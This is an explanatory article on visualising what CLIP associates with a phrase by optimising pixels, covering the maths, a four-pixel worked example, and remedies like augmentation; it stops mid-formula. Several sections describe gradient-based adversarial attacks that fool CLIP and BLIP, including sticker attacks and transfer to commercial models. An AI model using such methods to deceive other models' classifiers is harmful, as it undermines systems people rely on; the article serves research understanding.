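# Visualising what a joint text-image model associates with a phrase by optimising pixels

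## Joint text-image embeddings and the idea of visualising by optimisation

A joint text-image embedding model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. The embedding of a lighthouse photograph should be closer in direction to that of "a lighthouse by the sea" than to that of "a red bicycle", and software can use this difference to search, sort or label pictures. Both networks are encoders, so they output embeddings and cannot generate images.

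Such a model can still be used to produce a picture. Researchers start from an image of random noise, compute its embedding, and change the pixels a little at a time so that the embedding moves closer to that of a chosen phrase. They call this search inversion and its result the inverted image. The inverted image is some evidence of what the model associates with the phrase. How good the evidence is depends heavily on the details of the search, because many images that look meaningless to a person also have embeddings close to the target.

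### How CLIP compares images with text

OpenAI built the best-known model of this kind, CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), in 2021. Other groups have since trained open models in the same way, and these are often called CLIP too. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford and colleagues describe training the original on about 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text.

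The measure of a match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 0.96, and that of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of coordinates instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same.

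In OpenAI's *CLIP*, a plain-language account of the model, the training task is to pick out which of 32,768 text snippets really came with a given image. Each training step takes a batch of that many pairs, embeds every image and every caption, and computes the similarity of each image with each caption. That makes a little over a billion similarities, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. The step then adjusts the weights, the internal numbers that determine what each network computes, so that the true pairs score higher and the mismatched ones lower. Write $V(x)$ for the embedding of an image $x$ and $T(t)$ for that of a text $t$. For image $i$ in the batch, the probability of the right caption is

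$$P(t_i\mid x_i)=\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(V(x_i),T(t_i))\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s\cos(V(x_i),T(t_j))\big)}$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor and the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. Training maximises the logarithm of this quantity plus the logarithm of its mirror image, the probability of the right image given the caption, as *Visually Guided Decoding* (2025), a paper on recovering prompts from pictures, sets out.

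The training objective is entirely comparative, so an image embedding must contain the information that distinguishes the image's true caption from the other captions in the batch. It does not need to contain enough information to reconstruct the image.

CLIP can classify images without further training. To tell whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, a user embeds the photograph and the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", then picks the caption with the higher similarity to the photograph. Radford and colleagues did this with the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and got 76.2% of the images right. That matches the original ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, though CLIP used none of the 1.28 million labelled examples on which such classifiers train. OpenAI also found that the result can depend on how the user words the captions,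 so wording may also matter when a caption becomes the target of a search.

### Gradients with respect to pixels

Ordinary training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights. For each weight, an algorithm called backpropagation computes how fast the score would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, and a training step adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score.

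Backpropagation can compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels as well as the weights, because the score depends on both through the same chain of differentiable operations. This gives a rate of change for every colour value of every pixel, or 150,528 rates for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP. A program can then hold the weights fixed, move the pixels a short way along the gradient, encode the new image and repeat.

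The idea is older than CLIP by more than a decade. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to know what a single unit deep inside a network responds to. One could look through the training images for those that excite the unit most, but then one has to decide how many to keep and guess what they have in common. They proposed to construct the input instead:

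$$x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(\theta,x)$$

Here $h$ is the unit's activation, $\theta$ is the fixed weights, and $\rho$ is a fixed magnitude for the input, without which the search could raise the activation by making the pixel values larger. They called this activation maximisation. They used tiny images, with handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12, and ran each search from nine different random starts. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because this isn't mathematically guaranteed. The networks were also small by later standards, so the result is weak evidence that the same would happen with CLIP.

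Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, moved the target of optimisation from a unit in the middle of a network to a class at its output. Their network had learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 1.2 million photographs. They maximised the score of one class minus a penalty on the overall size of the pixel values. The resulting images showed outlines of the object, often several aspects of it at once.

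Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score of a class rather than its probability, and the pictures were better. A classifier computes probabilities by weighing each class's raw score against all the others, so a search can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the rest. In CLIP, cosine similarity with a single phrase resembles the raw score because it doesn't depend on other captions. As a result, nothing in the search penalises images that match many other phrases equally well.

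The method became widely known in 2015 through DeepDream. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described starting from noise and adjusting it towards "banana". This did not work well until they required the image to share some statistics with natural photographs, such as a correlation between neighbouring pixels. They also ran the process on existing photographs, amplifying whatever a chosen layer already responded to, until birds appeared in clouds.

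Mordvintsev and colleagues' most instructive pictures were of dumbbells, each with a muscular arm attached. The researchers made the plausible guess that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without somebody holding it. Later work on CLIP followed the same pattern of inference, with researchers reading an unexpected object in an optimised image as a trace of the training data.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah and colleagues, systematised existing practice by treating single neurons, whole channels, layers and classes as alternative targets for one procedure. The case for optimising an image rather than searching a dataset is causal. If a neuron responds strongly to photographs of dogs, the cause might be ears, fur or the lawn behind the dog, and the photographs alone don't distinguish between these. An optimised image contains what drives the activation up.

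A single optimised image can mislead. Olah and colleagues show a neuron whose optimised image looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they ran the optimisation several times and rewarded the images for differing from one another, some had no eyes, and they concluded that the neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur. One of the real photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. They also report that optimising without constraints produces noise dominated by adversarial patterns, which strongly affect the output but mean little to a person.

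### A phrase as the target

In their 2021 work on what they called multimodal neurons, OpenAI's researchers used feature visualisation on individual neurons in CLIP and found some that correspond to famous people, regions of the world and religious imagery. The optimisation targets were still parts of the image network, though, and a researcher had to find an interesting neuron before asking what it responded to.

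The text encoder removes that step. Any phrase has an embedding, and the embedding can serve as the target:

$$\max_x\;\cos\big(V(x),T(p)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the phrase and $x$ is the image. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) describes the same set-up as a reversal of CLIP's normal use. The text stays fixed, a canvas of adjustable values replaces the photograph, and gradients flow back through the frozen encoder to the canvas.

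An ImageNet classifier limits the targets to 1,000 classes chosen in advance. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP to optimise images for phrases such as "Floating castle held by balloons in the sky", "An excited crowd" and "The self concept". No photograph in a labelled dataset shows a floating castle held by balloons, and the self concept has no agreed appearance.

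*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) distinguishes activation maximisation, which searches for an image that increases a neuron's activation or a class score, from feature inversion, which reconstructs an image from the network's representation of it. Feature inversion always has at least one good solution, the original image. Inverting a phrase combines elements of both methods. Its target is a full embedding, as in feature inversion, but the embedding comes from text, and there may be no natural image that would produce it. Text and image embeddings tend to occupy separate regions of the space, which researchers call the modality gap.

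### What the pictures are for

Anyone who suspects an image generator of bias can request a hundred pictures of a nurse and look at them. CLIP outputs only numbers. A tester can compare its scores for existing captions and photographs, but this shows only the associations the tester thought to include. An image produced by inversion can contain things nobody asked about, as the dumbbell images did.

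CLIP's training data would be the obvious place to look, but OpenAI has never released them, only the method used to collect them. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for image-text pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Researchers who wanted data they could inspect trained their own versions of CLIP on the open LAION collections, which contain 400 million and, in a later release, 5.85 billion pairs. These allow a useful comparison, but LAION is a different collection, so searching it cannot settle what the original model was trained on.

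Kazemi and colleagues give both of these reasons and add the practical reason that developers have built CLIP's encoders into many other systems, so an odd association in CLIP may carry over to them. According to *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024), Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, uses OpenAI's CLIP to encode its prompts, and version 2.0 replaced it with an open model trained on LAION data. Language models that accept pictures commonly use an encoder of this type to process them. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still includes OpenAI's original in its comparison, alongside newer encoders such as MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP 2. These larger systems have to be tested directly to find out whether an association that appears in an inverted image has any effect in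 them.

### Prompting a diffusion model, and textual inversion

An image generator also produces a picture from a phrase, usually a far more attractive one, but the picture does not isolate what the text encoder associates with the phrase. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) explains how a latent diffusion model works. The program draws a block of random numbers, and a network trained to remove noise cleans it up step by step, guided by the encoded prompt. A decoder then turns the cleaned block into pixels. Both the denoising network and the decoder have learned from huge numbers of images what pictures look like. If the prompt is "a nurse" and the picture shows a woman, the text encoder may be responsible, or the denoising network, or both.

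unCLIP, the method behind OpenAI's generator DALL-E 2, both generates images and helps show what CLIP represents. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) describes training a diffusion decoder to invert CLIP's image encoder, so that it can turn one image embedding into many different pictures. According to the paper, these pictures show which features of an image CLIP captures and which it ignores. But the decoder fills in whatever the embedding leaves open, using what it learned about photographs in training. Pixel optimisation in its basic form avoids this problem because it uses no trained decoder, though some of the CLIP-guided art of 2021 searched through the settings of a pre-trained generator and so had the same problem.

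Textual inversion starts from pictures and searches for text, so it is the opposite of inverting a phrase, despite the similar name. Gal and colleagues start from three to five pictures of, say, a particular teapot, and search for a new "word" that makes a frozen generator reproduce it. This word is a vector in the text encoder's list of input word vectors. Users can then put it into ordinary sentences, for example to ask for the teapot on a beach.

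A version of this exists within CLIP, without a generator. *IsoCLIP* (2026) describes a 150-step search for an invented word that, placed after "a photo of", gives a text embedding matching an image. It also describes a search from text to image, which adjusts vectors inside the image encoder rather than pixels. This second search has the same target as inverting a phrase, but it doesn't produce a picture. *Visually Guided Decoding* also goes from image to text, but it searches for real, readable words with the help of a language model.

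### Scores for generated images

Studies of inverted images often borrow scores from research on image generators.

- **FID**, the Fréchet Inception Distance of *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), runs real and generated images through a standard classifier called Inception, summarises the features of each set by their mean and covariance, and measures the distance between the two summaries, so lower is better.
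- **IS**, the Inception Score of *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), is high when the same classifier assigns each generated image confidently to one class and the set as a whole covers many classes.
- **CLIPSIM**, from *GODIVA* (2021), a paper on generating video from text, is the CLIP similarity between a caption and each frame, averaged over the frames, which for a still picture is simply the similarity of picture and caption.

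CLIPSIM values are low in absolute terms even for output that fits its caption. For example, *Video Is Worth a Thousand Images* (2024), a survey of video generation, lists 0.2402 for GODIVA's videos. The survey also warns that CLIP-based scores are poor at capturing attributes, actions and interactions between objects. A more basic problem for inverted images is that the search has already maximised the quantity CLIPSIM reports. A high value from the same CLIP model therefore shows only that the optimiser worked, and even a picture of pure noise can get one.

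## The pixel optimisation, step by step, and why it produces noise

In its plainest form, inverting a phrase takes one pass through CLIP's text encoder and then some hundreds of passes through its image encoder. With $V$ and $T$ for the two encoders as before, the procedure for a phrase $p$ is:

1. Encode the phrase once and divide the result by its length. This gives a target vector $t$ of length 1.
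2. Fill an image $x$ with random values.
3. Compute the image's embedding, $e=V(x)$.
4. Compute the gradient of $\cos(e,t)$ with respect to the pixels.
5. Move the pixels a short way along the gradient: $x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x\cos(e,t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
6. Set any pixel value that has left the valid range back to the nearest limit, and return to step 3.

Many programs use the Adam optimiser for step 5, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adapts the step size separately for each pixel value. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) avoid step 6 by optimising unbounded numbers $u$ and giving the encoder $(1+\tanh u)/2$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Kazemi and colleagues add penalty terms to the objective and randomly alter the image before each encoding. They describe such penalties as a guard against images that decay into meaningless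 noise. The source of the noise is easier to see without any of these guards.

### The gradient

Since $t$ has length 1, the cosine similarity is $e\cdot t/\|e\|$. Differentiating this with respect to $e$ and applying the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\cos(e,t)=J^{\top}\,\frac{1}{\|e\|}\left(t-\cos(e,t)\,\frac{e}{\|e\|}\right)$$

The bracket is $t$ minus its component along $e$. That component drops out because moving the embedding along its own direction changes only its length, which cosine similarity ignores. The remainder is perpendicular to $e$, and its length is the sine of the angle between the two vectors, which is about 0.98 when the similarity is 0.2 and falls to zero as the vectors align. The bracket is divided by $\|e\|$ because a perpendicular step of a given size turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one.

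$J$ is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each coordinate of the embedding changes with each pixel value. For CLIP ViT-B/32, one of OpenAI's original models, it has 512 rows and 150,528 columns, or about 77 million entries. Backpropagation computes the product with $J^{\top}$ without writing out the table. This product converts a desired movement of the embedding into a change of the pixels. It weights each pixel pattern in proportion to its effect on the embedding, regardless of what the image looks like. If the encoder responds three times as strongly to one pattern as to another, the first pattern enters the update at three times the strength.

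Some programs minimise the squared angle between the embeddings instead of maximising its cosine. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, a method that uses CLIP to steer a pretrained image generator, call this loss the squared spherical distance. The Python library perceptor computes it, for embeddings $u$ and $v$ of length 1, as

$$2\arcsin^2\!\left(\frac{\|u-v\|}{2}\right)$$

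Two such vectors at an angle $\theta$ lie $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, so the arcsine recovers $\theta/2$ and the expression equals $\theta^2/2$. A descent step on this loss points in the same direction as an ascent step on the cosine, but its size is proportional to $\theta$ instead of $\sin\theta$. At a similarity of 0.2 the step is about 40% larger, and the two are practically equal when the vectors nearly match. The choice of loss affects how fast the search moves but doesn't reduce the noise.

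### A four-pixel example

An image of four grey pixels in a row is small enough to follow by hand. Let 0 stand for mid-grey, positive values for lighter and negative values for darker. Any such image is a mixture of four patterns:

- $a=(1,1,-1,-1)/2$, light on the left and dark on the right
- $b=(1,1,1,1)/2$, uniform brightness
- $c=(1,-1,1,-1)/2$, alternating light and dark, the equivalent of a fine checkerboard
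- $d=(1,-1,-1,1)/2$, light at both ends and dark in the middle

Each pattern has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Suppose that $a$ is the large, readable shape that a person would recognise, and that the encoder outputs two numbers:

$$V(x)=(a\cdot x+3\,c\cdot x,\;\; b\cdot x)$$

Let the phrase's embedding be $t=(1,0)$. The first number in the image's embedding rises three times as fast with a fine checkerboard as with a readable shape.

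The starting image is a faint uniform grey, $x=0.1b$. Its embedding is $(0,\,0.1)$, at right angles to the target, so the cosine similarity is 0 and the bracket in the gradient formula is $(1,0)$. Dividing by $\|e\|=0.1$ gives $(10,0)$, which the Jacobian converts into the pixel gradient $10(a+3c)$. One step of size 0.01 adds $0.1a+0.3c$ to the image, which changes the embedding to $(1.0,\,0.1)$ and raises the similarity to 0.995.

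So the search has practically finished after one step, and the image is mostly checkerboard. The sum of squared pixel changes is 0.01 for the readable shape and 0.09 for the checkerboard, so the checkerboard accounts for 90% of the total. A person would plainly recognise the shape in the image $0.1b+a$, which has the same embedding.

| Image | Pixel values | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
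| Start, $0.1b$ | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | (0, 0.1) | 0 |
| After one step | 0.25, −0.05, 0.15, −0.15 | (1.0, 0.1) | 0.995 |
| Readable, $0.1b+a$ | 0.55, 0.55, −0.45, −0.45 | (1.0, 0.1) | 0.995 |
| After one step, plus $0.4d$ | 0.45, −0.25, −0.05, 0.05 | (1.0, 0.1) | 0.995 |

The last three rows would look quite different to a person, but the encoder gives identical outputs for them. It does not respond to $d$, so adding or removing any amount of $d$ leaves the output unchanged. It also does not respond to the mixture $3a-c$, in which the effects of the readable shape and the checkerboard cancel. Gradually adding $0.3(3a-c)$ to the result of the search turns it into the readable image, and the similarity stays the same throughout.

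The search never makes that move, because the gradient contains only directions that change the score. For the same reason, if the starting noise had contained some $d$, the search would have left it there. The search takes the path that raises the score most for the least change to the pixels, and the readable solution needs ten times as much squared change as the checkerboard one. A second step wouldn't help either, because the pixel gradient is now about 300 times shorter and most of what remains lowers the overall brightness.

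The example assumes a linear encoder, but CLIP's Jacobian changes as the image changes, so the argument holds for CLIP only one small step at a time. The example also assumes the factor of 3. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real encoder is more sensitive to fine, meaningless patterns than to recognisable shapes.

### From four pixels to 150,528

The gap between image size and embedding size is far larger in CLIP. ViT-B/32 reduces 150,528 pixel values to 512 numbers, so at any image there are at least 150,016 independent directions in which a very small change leaves the embedding unchanged, compared with two in the example.

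Counting bits gives a cruder version of the same argument. An image stored at the usual 8 bits per pixel value takes about 1.2 million bits, while an embedding of 512 32-bit numbers takes 16,384. Enormous numbers of images must therefore share the same embedding, and nearly all possible images look like television static.

Fort and Whitaker describe the images that match one embedding as a region containing both interpretable pictures and noise-like patterns. They report that ordinary optimisation often produces an image that agrees almost perfectly with the target but looks like meaningless noise to people. They begin their comparison with such a pattern, made by optimising raw pixels, before changing how the program builds the image.

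The many-to-one relation explains why a match does not determine the image, and why even readable results can differ from one run to the next, but it doesn't explain why the plain search so reliably ends in noise. The encoder must also be more sensitive to noise-like patterns than to recognisable ones, as the toy encoder is by a factor of 3. Researchers can therefore also address the problem by training the encoder to be less sensitive to noise-like patterns.

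### Adversarial examples for CLIP

Adversarial examples are evidence that real encoders have this sensitivity. They are ordinary inputs with a small, deliberate change that alters a model's output but that a person barely notices, if at all. The attacker computes this change from the same kind of pixel gradient that inversion uses, but inversion starts from noise instead of a photograph and doesn't limit the size of the change. Fort and Whitaker note that researchers discovered adversarial attacks while trying to turn a network's internal representation back into an image.

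In January 2021, about a week after CLIP's release, Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* showed that the model was easy to attack. Fort had CLIP label tiny photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset by matching each one to the closest of ten class names, and it got 87.37% right. He then picked a wrong class and repeatedly adjusted the pixels along the gradient towards it. In fewer than 100 steps, CLIP typically gave the wrong class a probability above 90%, although the altered photographs still looked much like the originals.

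Fort also tested whether the alteration worked only for the exact word he had used. CLIP classified an aeroplane image altered towards "frog" as "toad" when he replaced the class names with near-synonyms. Another aeroplane image, altered towards "deer", matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers" better than the other descriptions, although the unaltered photograph had matched "vehicle that flies in the air". The effect was much weaker with such roundabout descriptions. He concluded that the altered image really looks like the broad concept to the model. For inversion, this suggests that a noise pattern optimised for a phrase can carry some of the phrase's meaning as CLIP represents it. However, Fort reports only examples, without success rates.

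*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) limits the scope of this conclusion. It reports that images altered to lower their similarity to a single caption of the form "A photo of a {label}" may fail to fool CLIP when they are compared with a richer description instead. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because this attack pushes an image away from its true label, whereas Fort pulled images towards a false one. Both are compatible with patterns tuned partly to the concept and partly to one particular wording.

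In March 2021 OpenAI described another weakness of CLIP: it tends to classify an object by whatever is written on a label attached to it. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort tested whether such labels could withstand pixel attacks. When he pasted handwritten stickers with the correct class names onto the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, CLIP's accuracy rose to 100%. But the legible labels offered little protection, because a faint, illegible pixel attack could still change CLIP's answer as easily as before.

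In one of his later tests, Fort let the attack alter only the pixels outside the sticker. It still reached 96% for the false class, compared with 98% when it could alter the whole image. When he restricted the attack to the sticker, it often failed. He then cut out a sticker altered towards "automobile" and pasted it onto other photographs. The probability of "automobile" rose a little, but the model still classified the photographs by their real content. Fort called the altered sticker brittle. Its small area may explain part of the failure, but the result still suggests that the pattern is specific to the image it was computed for, rather than a sign for "automobile" that works on any image.

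Researchers are still studying CLIP's sensitivity to such changes. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, report that imperceptible changes without meaning shift its embeddings. They also find that the shift is regular enough to use CLIP as a detector of adversarial attacks.

### Are the patterns features or flaws?

Suppose optimising pixels for "a lighthouse by the sea" produces coloured static with a high similarity to the phrase. One could discard the static as an encoder error or treat it as part of what the encoder has learned about lighthouses. Researchers have debated the same question about adversarial examples in general.

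Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue for the second reading. They define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates after an adversary has made the worst permitted small change $\delta$ to every image:

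$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A feature that passes the first test but fails the second is useful but non-robust. For example, a faint, fine texture might be slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. It would help a classifier, but an attacker could reverse it with changes too small to notice. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish between such a texture and a pair of ears.

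To test whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took training images, altered each one slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new images look mislabelled, such as a photograph of a dog marked "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

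| New labels in training | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed by the true class (for example, every dog becomes a cat) | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The last row has the lowest numbers but is the most informative. With random labels, the alterations might have made the visible content agree slightly with the new labels, and a follow-up found a small effect of this kind. With fixed labels, the visible content consistently indicates the wrong answer, so a classifier that had learned what dogs look like would call every dog in the test a cat. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the small alterations.

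Ilyas and colleagues ran another experiment that is close to inversion itself. For each training image, they recorded the activations in the last hidden layer of a standard classifier. They then started from an unrelated photograph and changed its pixels by gradient descent until its activations resembled the recorded ones. The results mostly still looked like the unrelated photographs, much as unused patterns in the starting image survive in the four-pixel example. Yet when a classifier was trained on these pictures, each labelled with the class of its corresponding training image, it was accurate on normal photographs and very easy to attack. Gradient descent had added information about the class that a classifier could use but people could not see.

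One objection is that the second classifier just copies the first, whose gradients produced the alterations. In a reply to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment on their work, Ilyas and his co-authors answered that the experiment also succeeds when the two networks have different architectures, which rules out copying weights. They argued that features must pass from one network to the other, and meaningless alterations would have contained none.

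Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial alterations are meaningless. He constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier and correspond to nothing in the data. These examples don't carry over to other networks, and training on them does not yield a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result. Their own experiments establish that other adversarial patterns are predictive.

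The result may not carry over simply to CLIP, which learned from captions, whereas the classifiers in the relabelling experiment learned from class labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared four ways of training a network. Non-robust features taken from label-trained classifiers became largely useless under the other methods, which learn without labels, while robust features remained as useful as natural ones. The paper therefore calls non-robust features shortcuts specific to a training method. If that applies to CLIP, the noise in its optimised images could contain patterns that help match captions with web images but are of little use for other tasks.

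There is also some evidence that people can partly read these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, reports an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label at rates well above chance. This suggests that the patterns sometimes have a visible connection with their target. It doesn't show that people could work out an unknown phrase from an inverted noise image, which is far harder than choosing between given labels.

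Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that the field still has no consensus on the cause, and propose one of their own. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The overlaps do little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once. An attacker can exploit them all together. If feature $i$ overlaps with the target feature by $\epsilon_i$, and the attacker raises it by $\delta_i$, the target feature appears to rise by

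$$\sum_i \delta_i\,\epsilon_i$$

If a feature overlaps with the target by 0.05 and is nudged by 0.1, it contributes only 0.005, but two hundred such features contribute 1. This would explain why adversarial patterns look like noise, since they are the sum of faint traces of many features that share only their overlap with the target.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, they counted active features using a second network trained to separate them. An attack of many small steps raised the average count in ResNet18's last stage from 126 to 351 per image. They could not vary superposition directly in ResNet18, so the causal claim is much better supported for the toy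 networks.

These accounts have different implications for how to treat a noisy inverted image. If the noise consists of predictive features, it is part of what the encoder associates with the phrase, and replacing it with a clean picture discards part of that association. Ilyas and colleagues make a similar point about visualisation methods that impose priors, which they say hide features the model uses. If the noise comes from quirks of one network, discarding it loses no information about the phrase. On the superposition account, the noise does contain traces of real features, but many of them would be features of other things, and decoding the noise might reveal little about lighthouses.

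The evidence supports a mixture, in unknown proportions. The relabelling experiments used image classifiers, and the superposition experiments used toy networks and ResNet18, so neither set measures how much of each kind CLIP's noise contains. Fort's paraphrases suggest that some of the noise follows the meaning of the phrase. A readable inverted image should therefore count as a selective view of the association, because the methods that make it readable exclude patterns the encoder responds to.

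### BLIP's captions for optimised noise

Park (2025), in *Investigating the Invertibility of Multimodal Latent Spaces*, ran a similar search on BLIP, an image-captioning model. Researchers can read BLIP's caption for the noise at each stage, whereas CLIP gives only a similarity score.

The thing optimised was an image of 384 by 384 pixels, and the target was the sentence "A red apple on a wooden table." In place of cosine similarity, the search minimised cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words of the target. Park ran it from random noise and from a photograph of bananas, with Adam and with a close variant called AdamW. These are the captions that BLIP produced along the way with Adam:

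| Step | Starting from noise | Starting from the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | this is an image of a television screen with a red background | there is a bunch of bananas sitting on a wooden table |
| 10 | an image of a green background with small squares | there is a bunch of bananas sitting on a wooden table |
| 100 | a red apple on a wooden table | a red apple on a wooden table |
| 1,000 | a red apple on a wooden table | a red apple on a wooden table |
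| 10,000 | a red apple on a wooden table | a red strawberry on a wooden table |

The first caption is a fair description of static. By step 100 BLIP captioned the image as an apple on a table, but Park judged the image completely unsuccessful as a picture of an apple. Late in one of the four runs, the caption changed to a strawberry. In the AdamW run, which started from the same photograph, the apple stayed in the caption to the end.

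Park also scored the optimised images with CLIP, which had no part in the search. For simple objects, the score rose from 0.2079 for the starting noise to 0.2165 after 1,000 steps. For scenes with several things in them it rose from 0.2083 to 0.2116, and for abstract concepts from 0.2471 to 0.2538. Optimising against BLIP therefore barely raised CLIP's score. The score would probably have risen more if BLIP's noise had consisted mainly of predictive features that both models share. The small rise fits better with quirks of BLIP or shortcuts tied to how it was trained. Some adversarial images do transfer between models, however. According to Fort and Whitaker, an earlier study built images that transferred to the commercial models GPT-4, Claude and Gemini.

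The same thing happened with sound. Park optimised the input of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, starting from random values in a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment. After 3,000 steps, Whisper transcribed the result as "A red apple on a wooden table." The result was still chaotic noise when converted back to audio. A standard score of speech quality stayed between 1.02 and 1.11 throughout the tests, close to the bottom of its scale.

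Park concludes that BLIP's internal representation is "completely incapable of reconstructing visual semantics from textual goals", and attributes this to BLIP being a discriminative model, trained to recognise or describe inputs rather than generate them. The experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. The method Park describes uses no augmentations or image prior, and such a search tends to end in noise whether or not the model contains the information for a picture. In the four-pixel example, the search ended mostly in checkerboard even though the readable image matched the target equally well. Fort and Whitaker obtained recognisable scenes from unmodified CLIP models, which are also discriminative, by changing only the search.

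## Random transformations and smoothness penalties

The easiest way to get a readable picture out of CLIP is to change the score that the search maximises, while still optimising pixels directly and keeping the encoder fixed. One change is to score many randomly altered copies of the image instead of the image itself. Another is to subtract a penalty for features far more common in noise than in photographs, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels.

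### Averaging over altered copies

At every step the program makes $n$ copies of the image and gives each a different random change, called an augmentation. This may be a small shift or rotation, a change of colour or some added noise. With $A_i$ for the change to copy $i$, the search becomes

$$\max_x\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(V(A_i(x)),T(p)\big)$$

Kazemi and colleagues justify the random transformations by analogy with labels. A slightly rotated photograph of a bird still shows a bird, so if an image matches a phrase, its altered copies should match too. A noise pattern tuned to exact pixel positions will usually stop matching when the image is altered.

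The gradient of the new score is the average of $n$ gradients. Backpropagation passes each one back through its own augmentation, so it shifts a gradient back to the left if the program shifted that copy to the right. Averaging then keeps the pixel changes that improve every copy's score and cancels those that improve one copy's score but worsen another's.

In the four-pixel example the cancellation is exact. Take two copies, the image itself and the image moved one pixel to the right, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front. At the uniform grey start, the plain gradient was $10(a+3c)$. Moving a uniform image doesn't change it, so the second copy produces the same gradient, which then has to move back one pixel to the left. That turns the half-light, half-dark pattern $a$ into $d$, and the checkerboard $c$ into its own negative. The average is

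$$\tfrac12\big[10(a+3c)+10(d-3c)\big]=10\cdot\frac{a+d}{2}$$

The checkerboard has gone, leaving $(a+d)/2=(0.5,\,0,\,-0.5,\,0)$, a coarse pattern with one light pixel, one dark pixel and mid-grey between them. This slows the search. A step of size 0.01 now raises the similarity from 0 to only 0.45, whereas the plain search reached 0.995. Further steps raise it towards 1 without bringing back the checkerboard.

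The result depends on the shift, though. If the second copy moves by two pixels, the checkerboard lines up with itself and remains, while $a$ becomes $-a$ and cancels. Averaging over all four possible shifts cancels both patterns and leaves the search no gradient, because the toy encoder is linear and responds to its shape in one position only. Averaging works on CLIP because CLIP learned from photographs in which the same kind of object appears in many positions, sizes and lighting conditions, so a recognisable lighthouse can raise the similarity in most of the copies.

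Added noise smooths the encoder's response. If $f$ is any function of the image and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging over the noise replaces $f$ with

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

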